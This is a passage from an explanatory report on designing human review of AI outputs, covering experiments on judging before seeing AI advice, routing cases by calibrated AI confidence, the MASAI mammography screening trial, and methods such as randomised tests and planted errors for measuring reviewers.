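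Judging first had little effect on accuracy, which was 90% in that group and 91% in the other. On the findings with the most reliable right answers, the radiologists who judged first did slightly worse when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly better when it was wrong (66% against 62%). The groups were too small to establish differences of this size.

The extra step added no noticeable time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, saying it had helped on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged (6% against 11%). A designer who wants a third person to see such disagreements therefore shouldn't leave the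 referral to the reviewer.

The software pre-filled every answer as "0%" or "no", and about three-quarters of the radiologists' probability estimates stayed at 0%. Many of those findings were absent, but you can't tell from a log whether a radiologist considered a "no" or skipped the question. A reviewer's first entry is better evidence of their judgment if they have to fill it in themselves.

### Fewer wrong rejections and fewer catches

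Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs answered "match" or "mismatch" without a confidence rating. In the last of their three experiments, each of 86 people judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's verdict visible from the start, and 40 by answering first. When they answered first, they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and then answered again.

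The table converts the published shares into numbers per 1,000 pairs.

| Answer | Wrong where the AI was right (925 pairs) | Wrong where the AI was wrong (75 pairs) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict visible from the start | 56 | 21 | 923 |
| Judging first, before any verdict | 98 | 19 | 883 |
| Judging first, final answer | 40 | 28 | 932 |

The difference between 923 and 932 could be due to chance. The differences in the other two columns are statistically significant, and they don't fit Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delaying advice and showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance, but that people then ignore correct advice more often.

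People who judged first rejected 41% of the correct verdicts they were shown, whereas people who saw every verdict from the start rejected 6%. But those who judged first saw only the verdicts they had already disagreed with, which left out all the easy pairs. Across all pairs, they rejected fewer correct verdicts (40 against 56). A message that the AI disagrees may prompt people to look again at the pairs that need it.

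The same selection affects the figures for over-reliance. People who judged first accepted 16% of the wrong verdicts they saw, while people who saw every verdict from the start accepted 28%. But in another 19 cases per 1,000, the people who judged first had made the same mistake as the AI, so no contradiction appeared. With these cases included, they caught 62% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 72% for people who saw its verdicts from the start.

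The people who judged first caught 74% of the AI's errors before they saw its verdicts. After seeing them, they changed some of those correct judgments to match the AI. They could not catch any more of its errors at this stage, because wherever they had missed one, the AI's verdict agreed with their own. But they also corrected 58 of their own errors per 1,000 pairs. The results on the AI's errors come from only nine pairs of faces, so another set of photographs could give quite different catch rates.

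In the two earlier experiments, people could ask for help without having to answer first. In one, 80 people could request the AI's verdict. They did so for 26.5% of face pairs and were about as accurate as when they always saw it. In the other, 77 people always saw the verdict and could request the similarity score behind it, which measured how alike the faces were, not the chance that the verdict was right. After requesting the score, they followed the verdict less often, even when it was right. They had probably asked because they already doubted the verdict, so the score may not have caused them to reject it.

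### A fixed order in forensic science

Forensic scientists developed a stricter version of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, then records its features and states a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's print. The method limits later changes to this first analysis and requires a record of them, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains.

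The second reviewer judges first because people can find what they already expect in ambiguous evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the paper's own experiment, random similarity scores that seemed to come from face-recognition software changed how alike faces looked to participants.

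The idea goes back at least to *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about interpreting DNA evidence. The FBI also moved towards a linear approach after wrongly matching a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change was partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts start with the evidence itself, then receive other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for doing this in real cases.

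Under the same rule, a fact-checker reviewing the bridge claim would see the AI's quotations from newspapers before its verdict and confidence, and would make an entry after each stage. The log would then show whether a source or the AI's opinion changed the fact-checker's mind. None of the experiments on judging first tested this version.

Forensic examiners eventually need the suspect's print to make a comparison. But a second reviewer can often decide without the first reviewer's opinion, so an organisation may also choose never to reveal it.

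Fixing the order doesn't guarantee that people keep their first judgement. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. Whether they saw the autopsy or the surrounding circumstances first, they changed their conclusions from the autopsy to fit the circumstances. That may have been reasonable, since the autopsy contributes little to the decision in such cases. The order can also be hard to apply outside a laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is unclear how investigators could follow it at a crime scene.

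### Which entry to use

Judging first works best for a second reviewer whose job is to give an independent vote, as long as whoever combines the votes uses the reviewer's first answer, because the revised answer partly reflects the AI's opinion.

Judging first also suits a reviewer who has to catch the AI's errors, if every case where the reviewer's first entry disagrees with the AI goes to someone else. In the face-matching experiment, that rule would have flagged 56 of the AI's 75 errors per 1,000 pairs, while the final answers caught 47. It would have sent 154 pairs to a third person, including 98 that the AI had judged correctly.

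In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure of this kind, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate in every dataset than letting a person accept or reject the AI's advice, which Berger and colleagues attribute to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad. In the face-matching experiment, people settled about 68% of their 154 disagreements with the AI correctly, so a tie-breaker there would have had to beat that rate on harder-than-average pairs.

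Judging first has the weakest support when the reviewer only has to make the final decision. In the experiments with meals, X-rays and faces, reviewers were about as accurate when they judged first as when they saw the AI's verdict immediately. These experiments also don't show whether reviewers who judge first should then see the AI's confidence along with its verdict. Adding the confidence had mixed effects in the 2023 experiment with blurred pictures, where everyone answered first.

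## Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review

In the experiments on judging first, a person looked at every case. An organisation with thousands of claims to check may prefer to accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and send only the doubtful claims to people. This routing slightly improved accuracy in the DeepMind study, but the researchers chose the confidence cut-off by trying different values on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues developed a more general method for choosing the cut-off, which designers can also use to decide whether people should see the AI's confidence on the cases they receive.

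### When a person adds something

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a claim is true. This number gives both the AI's verdict and its confidence. If x is 5%, the AI is 95% confident that the claim is false, and an organisation that accepts this verdict has a 95% chance of being right. In general, the chance that the AI's verdict is right is the larger of x and 1 − x.

V(x) is the share of claims that people get right when they see x. The rule for routing compares the two:

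accept the AI's verdict if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise send the claim to a person

Suppose people who see 5% beside a claim are right 88% of the time. The AI's verdict is right 95% of the time on such claims, so the organisation should accept the AI's verdict. If people who see 45% are right 63% of the time, they should decide those claims, because the AI is right only 55% of the time.

An ideal reviewer would never do worse than the AI, so keeping cases with high AI confidence away from people improves accuracy only if people misjudge what they see or search less because of it. V(x) reflects both problems, so the designer doesn't need to know which one is occurring.

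The shape of V(x) also determines how much of the AI's confidence to show. If the curve is convex (bends upwards like a bowl), people should see the AI's exact probability on every claim they review. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who saw 24% were right an estimated 73% of the time, and people who saw 81% were right about 79% of the time. Suppose people review 42 claims of the first kind and 58 of the second. They will get about 76 of the 100 right if they see the separate figures, but only about 64 if the system shows the average, 57%, on every claim.

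The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For this to be true, claims labelled 57% because the AI is unsure must be as hard for people as a mixed batch that averages 57%. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because claims the AI is confident about may also be easier for people.

### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 adults in the United States in July 2024 and gave each 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. They asked it whether each statement was true or false and computed a score by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. They then calibrated each score by replacing it with the share of true statements among those with similar scores.

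Each participant saw the statement, the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They gave their own probability and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the two did well on different statements. When the AI showed 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI's verdict was no better than chance. When it showed less than 33% or more than 69%, people did worse than if they had copied it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI showed 100% than when it showed 50%.

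In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used these results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be. Before running the second stage, they publicly committed to the arrangements they would test. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Second-stage accuracy |
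|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Nothing | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | Its exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Nothing | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Its exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

(The 73.5% is the accuracy measured in the first stage. For the two routing rows, the researchers observed people's accuracy on the cases they received and calculated the AI's accuracy on the others from its calibrated probabilities.)

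People who had to decide every case scored about 3.5 points higher when they saw the AI's probability than when they saw nothing from the AI. This gain reflects the verdict and the confidence together, because no group saw the verdict alone. Even with the probability, these reviewers scored a point below the AI alone. Using the AI's confidence to choose which cases people reviewed, and showing them the probability, beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a statistically significant difference.

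Seeing the AI's probability made a difference of only 0.2 points on the cases routed to people, which could easily be due to chance. When people saw nothing from the AI, they received only the statements to which it gave a probability between 40% and 67%, and a probability in that range is weak evidence of whether a statement is true. This agrees with the DeepMind study, where the AI's verdict and confidence did not clearly improve overall accuracy on low-confidence sentences.

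Routing also saved time. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement when they saw the AI's probability and decided every case. With routing, the average across all statements, including those nobody reviewed, was 20.0 seconds if people saw the probability and 16.0 if they didn't. An organisation might value saving over half its reviewers' time more than the two or three points of accuracy.

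The largest error in the predictions was for people with no information from the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think that the statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, which breaks the method's assumption. The effect was small here, but it could be larger where people and the AI have nearly the same evidence and so find the same cases hard.

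Using one cut-off for all participants was good enough. When the researchers recalculated the arrangements separately for groups that differed in task performance, effort, overconfidence or understanding of the instructions, predicted accuracy improved by about half a point at most.

### Why people did worse than a confident AI

A person who rejects a good verdict from the AI may think too little of the AI or too much of their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the two. For a claim that is as likely to be true as false beforehand, their simplest model is

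log-odds of final answer = b × log-odds of AI's probability + c × log-odds of own evidence

An ideal reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the AI's would have b = 1 and c = 1. The participants gave the AI slightly too little weight (b = 0.8) and their own evidence far too much (c = 1.6).

Suppose that, after searching, a fact-checker thinks the bridge claim is 70% likely to be true, and the AI shows 20%. Weighing both correctly gives 37%, so the fact-checker should answer "false". Weighing them as the participants did gives 56%, so the fact-checker would answer "true".

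In a fuller version of the model, correcting the weight people put on their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they put on the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The participants' own ratings also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

An earlier experiment, which Agarwal ran on radiologists with other colleagues in 2023, points to the opposite cause. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, so they gave their own evidence about the right weight but largely ignored the AI. With those weights, the person in the bridge example would reach 59% and also answer "true". The two groups would need different training, because telling fact-checkers that the AI is reliable would not address their overconfidence in their own searches. Agarwal and colleagues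 suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is only a guess, because there is just one experiment of each kind.

Putting in less effort did less harm than misjudging evidence. The clearest loss from reduced effort was on statements the AI rated below 25%, where people who saw the rating were about 2.7 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer from their own evidence than people who saw nothing from the AI. People also searched less on statements the AI rated above 75%, but their evidence was hardly any worse. The researchers had not planned this analysis or the one on overconfidence in advance, so both are less reliable than the comparison of arrangements.

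Simple routing captured nearly all the benefit available from these people and this AI. A more elaborate system could record each person's probability and use a statistical formula to combine it with the AI's. The researchers built such a formula from the participants' answers, and it was right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the 74.9% from routing.

### What a better AI changes

GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. They assumed that people who see a given probability are as accurate as they were in 2024, and did not test this with a new experiment.

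| AI | AI alone | People decide every case and see its probability | Routing, with its probability visible | Share of cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every case would now lower accuracy by more than three points. Routing would still send about one statement in seven to people, but their reviews would raise accuracy only about 0.4 points above the AI's own. Most of the statements they received would be close to the cut-off, where people are only slightly more accurate than the AI.

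Even this small contribution from people may be an overestimate. In 2024, they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they often had evidence that the AI lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol had web access in the recalculation. If it reads the same pages as the people who check it, they will make more of the same mistakes as the AI, and their accuracy on the cases it is unsure about could fall below the old curve.

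The labels also become a problem at this level of accuracy. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous on 12. The AI's real error rate may therefore be well below 14%, and the experiment can no longer reliably measure small differences between people and the AI.

### The errors that nobody reviews

A weakness of routing is that no person sees the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, so reviewers catch none of the errors among accepted verdicts.

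In the experiment, the arrangement that routed cases without showing people the AI's probability accepted the AI's verdict without review when the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 40% or at 68% or higher. The AI was wrong about 24% of the statements it called false in the lower range and 19% of those it called true in the upper range. The published averages imply that about 680 of every 1,000 statements fell into these two ranges, with about 135 errors among them. People made about 115 errors on the remaining 320. More than half of the errors in the final answers were therefore in verdicts that nobody had reviewed.

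Sending those 680 statements to people as well would not have raised overall accuracy. The three-level arrangement was almost the same as doing this, since people decided every statement and saw 24% or 81% on the ones where the AI was confident. Its predicted score was 732 correct answers in 1,000, compared with 748 for routing. People would have corrected some of the AI's confident errors but overturned more of its correct verdicts.

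This answers the objection only if all errors are equally bad and the AI's confidence stays calibrated. A newspaper that cares much more about wrongly calling a true statement false than the reverse could send all confident verdicts of "false" to people. Poor calibration is harder to deal with, because routing removes the reviews that would reveal it.

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 verdicts, 8,000 of them with 95% confidence, and people review only the other 2,000. If the confidence is calibrated, 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed verdicts are wrong. If the AI is right on only 90% of them, perhaps because people now submit a different kind of claim, 800 are wrong. The records of the human reviews look the same in both cases, because they cover none of those 8,000 verdicts.

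The usual response is to audit a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If careful reviewers check 400 of the 8,000, they should find about 20 errors when the AI is calibrated and about 40 when it is right only 90% of the time. A calibrated AI would rarely produce more than 30 by chance, so the audit would reveal the overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues did not test audits, but they point out that a designer who has the right answers for a sample of cases can recalibrate the AI and adjust it again as the cases slowly change. Recalibration also moves the cut-off, and more cases go to people.

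An audit of this size can estimate how common confident errors are, but it leaves nearly all of them uncorrected. It covers 5% of the accepted verdicts, so if 400 are wrong, it will find about 20. It can also overlook a problem confined to one subject. If claims about old bridges make up 1% of the accepted verdicts, the sample will contain about four of them, too few to show that the AI is unreliable on bridges.

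The auditors need better evidence than an ordinary second reviewer has. A blinded reviewer who is right 80% of the time would dispute about 92 of the 400 verdicts, and most of the disputed verdicts would be correct. Counting every dispute as an AI error would put the AI's error rate at 23% instead of 5%.

### When showing less works better

The fact-checking experiment supports showing people the AI's exact probability, but in other studies people sometimes did better with less information. Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with three of these studies.

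In a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters who received more precise AI assessments put in nearly 40% less effort, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probability reduced the time people took by only about 8%, and the direct benefit of the information outweighed the loss.

A loss of effort can reverse the advice. Suppose an AI gives 55% to half of the claims and 95% to the other half. People who see 55% search hard and are right 65% of the time. People who see 95% barely search and are right 85% of the time, so the average is 75%. If the AI instead shows 75% for every claim, people might keep searching and be right 80% of the time, in which case blurring the probability would help. If the organisation allowed it, accepting the AI's verdict on the 95% claims and having people review only the 55% claims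 would also get 80% right, with half as many claims to review.

In the 2023 experiment with radiologists, withholding the AI's assessment improved accuracy on some cases. This is less surprising than it would be for an ideal reviewer, because those radiologists made poor use of the AI. In the third study, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Ruru Hoong (2025), a recommendation with only two levels worked better than exact probabilities. The AI in that study already had all the information that people had, so the best decision was always to follow it, and people did so more often with the two-level recommendation. In the fact-checking data, too, a two-level signal would be best if the designer's only aim were to make people agree with the AI.

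A designer might also try to overcome people's reluctance by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of displaying 100% whenever the AI's actual figure was 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people kept responding to the displayed figures as before, accuracy would reach 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for unaltered figures, because the exaggeration hides differences between cases.

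Rounding the AI's confidence is much less harmful than exaggerating it. People who saw one of three levels did as well as people who saw the exact probability. A traffic-light display could probably work as well, if users know how often the AI is right for each colour. The experiment showed the levels as percentages, so it did not test colours or words.

### Breast screening with an AI risk score

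A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used routing on real patients. An AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read each woman's mammograms. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI-supported reading and 52,872 in the group with ordinary double reading. The trial assigned them at random between April 2021 and December 2022.

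In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and report on the first 80,000 women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The score ranks examinations by risk and doesn't give a probability of cancer, but the results in the AI group show that it serves a similar purpose to a confidence score.

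| AI's risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists in the AI group were informed reviewers. They saw the risk score for every examination in their list of cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without further help, then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. When two radiologists read a case, the second also saw the first one's assessment. Second readers in the comparison group saw the first reader's assessment too, but nobody in that group saw the AI's output.

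Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk and told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with this flag, of whom 136 had cancer, so they evidently did not accept the AI's warning without question.

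*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for the full trial. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
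|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more interval cancers than ordinary double reading, and AI-supported reading met that limit. Its interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a reduction.

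The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman.

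#### What produced the gain

The AI group differed from the comparison group in that one radiologist read most of the cases, and readers saw the risk scores and some marks. The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Routing probably explains the saved work, and the AI's scores and marks probably explain the extra cancers found. A single reader normally finds about 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than two readers do, according to an earlier analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, so routing alone would probably lower detection slightly. A Korean study in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* is more informative about assistance, because one radiologist read each case with or without the AI's support. Detection was 13.8% higher with the support, and the number of recalls did not change significantly.

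Lång and her team are now studying how the AI affects the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. They are running the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms, which will let them compare radiologists who saw a low or high score with radiologists who judged similar cases without a score.

The results may also depend on the setting. All the radiologists worked at one hospital, and only those with more than two years' experience could read cases alone. Lång and colleagues found no sign of harmful automation bias, since the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, but they warn that readers could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

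#### Cancers with a low score

MASAI's design was more cautious about confident errors than that of the fact-checking experiment. Mammograms with a low AI score were read by one person instead of two, so a person still saw every mammogram. However, that reader could see the low score, and no second reader checked their decision.

Lång and colleagues report that about 45% of interval cancers in earlier studies with the same version of the AI had received the top score at the previous screening. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule, though a second reader could have caught only those already visible at that screening.

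A newer AI may not solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update would have sent more of the cancers that radiologists already find to a second reader, but no more of the cancers they miss.

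## How to design and test a second review

The Swedish trial introduced the AI's scores, its marks and a new division of work together. Anyone setting up a second review of AI outputs has to decide separately what the second reviewer sees, when they see it, and who settles disagreements. The best choices depend on the second reviewer's job. Published experiments can suggest a starting point, but their results vary so much with the AI, the people and the cases that an organisation also needs to test its own review.

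### A starting design for each job

| The second reviewer's job | What to show, and when | Who settles disagreements | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the final decision | The AI's evidence from the start, plus its verdict and confidence if the confidence is calibrated on local cases | The second reviewer | If the AI alone is more accurate than people who see its output, accept its verdict |
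| Give an independent vote | The case and any source material, but nothing the AI concluded | Whoever combines the votes | If nobody will combine the votes, treat the job as a final decision |
| Catch the AI's errors | The case first, and the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own | A third person with more time or better evidence | If the third person can't settle the extra disputes accurately, or they cost too much, show the verdict from the start |

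The argument for showing the final decision-maker the AI's verdict and confidence is strongest when that person decides every case. People in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gained about 3.5 percentage points under that arrangement. If the reviewer receives only the cases on which the AI is unsure, the AI's verdict adds little, and selected quotations from its sources may be more useful.

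Someone voting independently may need a source that only the AI has searched, such as the newspaper archive in the bridge case. The organisation can give every voter the archive page without the AI's conclusion, but they may all misread it.

When the job is to catch errors, the software should forward a disagreement as soon as the reviewer's first entry differs from the AI's verdict, before the reviewer can switch to that verdict. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose a similar separation for scientific journals and conferences. A referee could not recommend rejecting a paper on the basis of a criticism until someone else had checked the evidence for that criticism. They argue for this separation but haven't tested it.

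### Checking the AI's confidence on local cases

Before showing reviewers a confidence level, or using it to choose which cases they see, a designer should check it against careful answers to cases from the organisation's own queue. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives an example from public services of what can go wrong without this check.

Yorke used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with labels from human coders. She ran the model in eight setups that different organisations might reasonably choose, which differed slightly in the instructions or the form of the answer. Her software also derived a score between 0 and 1 for each answer from the probabilities the model gave to possible topics. She then applied the same rule to all eight setups, sending any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person.

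| Setup | Sent to a person | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons step by step before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Across all eight setups, accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers sent to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. A designer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that one setup had almost eliminated human review.

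The step-by-step setup probably failed because of how the software extracted the score. It may have read the probabilities before the model reached its final answer, so the score may not describe that answer. Yorke warns that none of the scores are calibrated. Even in the default setup, answers with a score of at least 0.99 matched the human label only 83.6% of the time, although some of those labels are debatable. No people reviewed the answers in her experiment, so it shows which cases would reach a reviewer but not what the reviewer would do with them.

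A basic local check needs a few hundred cases at each level of confidence. Suppose 180 of 200 verdicts labelled "95% confident" are right. That is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the AI is overconfident at this level. The designer can change the label to 90%, or hide the confidence if it doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Any change to the model or its instructions requires a new check.

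### A randomised test

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers should see the AI's output is to randomly choose which cases they review blinded. Suppose an AI has judged 2,000 claims and is right on 90% of them. The software randomly assigns half of the claims to blinded review and half to informed review, and each reviewer gets some of both. Once the right answers are known, every claim falls into one of four groups. The figures below are invented.

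| Result per 1,000 claims | Blinded | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, reviewer corrects it (error corrected) | 60 | 45 |
| AI wrong, reviewer gives the same answer (error kept) | 40 | 55 |
| AI right, reviewer gives the same answer (correct verdict kept) | 810 | 873 |
| AI right, reviewer gives a wrong answer (false overturn) | 90 | 27 |
| Right if the reviewer's answer is final | 870 | 918 |

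If the reviewer makes the final decision, this organisation should show them the AI's output, because informed reviewers get 918 claims right and blinded reviewers get 870. If the reviewer is there to catch errors, blinding looks better, since it raises the share of errors caught from 45% to 60%. But it also raises the number of disagreements that someone has to settle from 72 to 150.

#### The price of the extra catches

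If an arbitrator settles 90% of disputes correctly, blinded review ends with 945 right answers per 1,000 and informed review with 938. Informed review gives more right answers if the arbitrator is right on less than about 81% of disputes. This assumes that the arbitrator does equally well on both sets of disputes. The organisation should check this, because the disputes that remain when reviewers can see the AI's verdict may be harder or easier than those from blinded review.

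The seven extra right answers also take time. If each arbitration takes ten minutes, the 78 additional disputes add 13 hours. If a blinded review takes a minute longer than an informed one, 1,000 reviews add almost 17 hours. The total is about 30 hours, or roughly four hours for each additional right answer. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a minor date in a newspaper article.

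Blinding did not slow reviewers in the DeepMind study, so a designer should measure the time per case with and without blinding. Ghanem also suggests comparing the time reviewers have with the time a competent person needs. If reviewers have less than that, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as oversight.

#### Running it well

The people who establish the right answers should not see the AI's verdict or the second reviewer's. If they do, they may copy a mistake, and the test will count it as a correct answer.

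Establishing 2,000 right answers takes a lot of work, but when claims are either true or false, a designer can learn much from the disputes alone. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of AI errors, so the designer can compare the groups by checking only the 222 disputes. Those checks are enough to show that blinded reviewers corrected 60 errors and made 90 false overturns, while informed reviewers corrected 45 and made 27. To measure the catch rate, the designer also has to check a sample of the cases on which the reviewer and the AI agree, because those cases contain the uncaught errors.

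If the first reviewer is a person, the software should assign the case only after it has saved their verdict, so that the reviewer doesn't know whether a colleague will see that verdict. Seeing an AI's confidence can also affect how people judge later cases, so an organisation with enough reviewers can assign people, instead of cases, to the two kinds of review.

To isolate the effect of the confidence, the test needs a third group of reviewers who see the first reviewer's verdict but not the confidence. The test is impossible for some judgements because there are no known right answers to score reviewers against. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can establish how novel or important a scientific paper is at the time referees have to judge it.

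### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Many organisations will find it easier to record how often reviewers agree with or override the AI than to find out who was right. In the example, informed reviewers agree with the AI on 92.8% of claims and override it on 7.2%. Of those 72 overrides, 45 are corrections and 27 are false overturns.

A reviewer who overrode 72 verdicts at random would have the same rates. Since the AI is wrong on one claim in ten, this reviewer would correct about seven errors and change about 65 correct verdicts to wrong ones. The final answers would be right on 842 claims instead of 918.

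Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, which identifies a reviewer who never overrides an AI known to make mistakes. But a reviewer whose override rate matches the AI's error rate may still be overriding the wrong verdicts. In the Strasbourg mammography study, second readers changed 281 of 1,760 readings, and we know only from the detailed counts that 213 of those changes were corrections.

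The rates are also hard to interpret over time. Suppose a new version of the AI is right on 97% of claims, and informed reviewers still correct 45% of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct verdicts. The override rate falls from 7.2% to about 4.3%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the reviewers have become lazy. They behave as they did before, but they now correct about 14 errors per 1,000 claims and introduce about 29, so a review that used to raise accuracy now lowers it. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the test when the AI improves as well as when it gets worse.

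### Planted errors

The randomised test is least precise in measuring how often reviewers catch AI errors, because there are so few errors. With 100 AI errors in each group, the 15-point difference in catch rates has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. An organisation can collect evidence faster by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

For a catch rate p measured on n planted errors, the usual 95% margin is

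margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. If ten reviewers share the 100 errors equally and one of them catches eight out of ten, that person's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ranking individual reviewers therefore takes many more planted errors than estimating the team's catch rate.

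The formula assumes that each planted error is a separate piece of evidence. Showing the same five errors to 20 reviewers also produces 100 results, but those results depend heavily on how hard the five errors are to spot.

Planted errors should resemble the AI's own. If the screen shows the AI's confidence, planted errors need the same spread of confidence as real ones. Otherwise, the test may include only errors that the AI would have marked as doubtful. Planted errors should also be rare, because people search harder when errors are common. The queue also needs verdicts known to be correct, since a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. If the reviewer misses a planted error, the software must remove it before anyone acts on it.

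#### What experts caught in teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated everything alone. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, but no stated confidence. They recorded how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to use.

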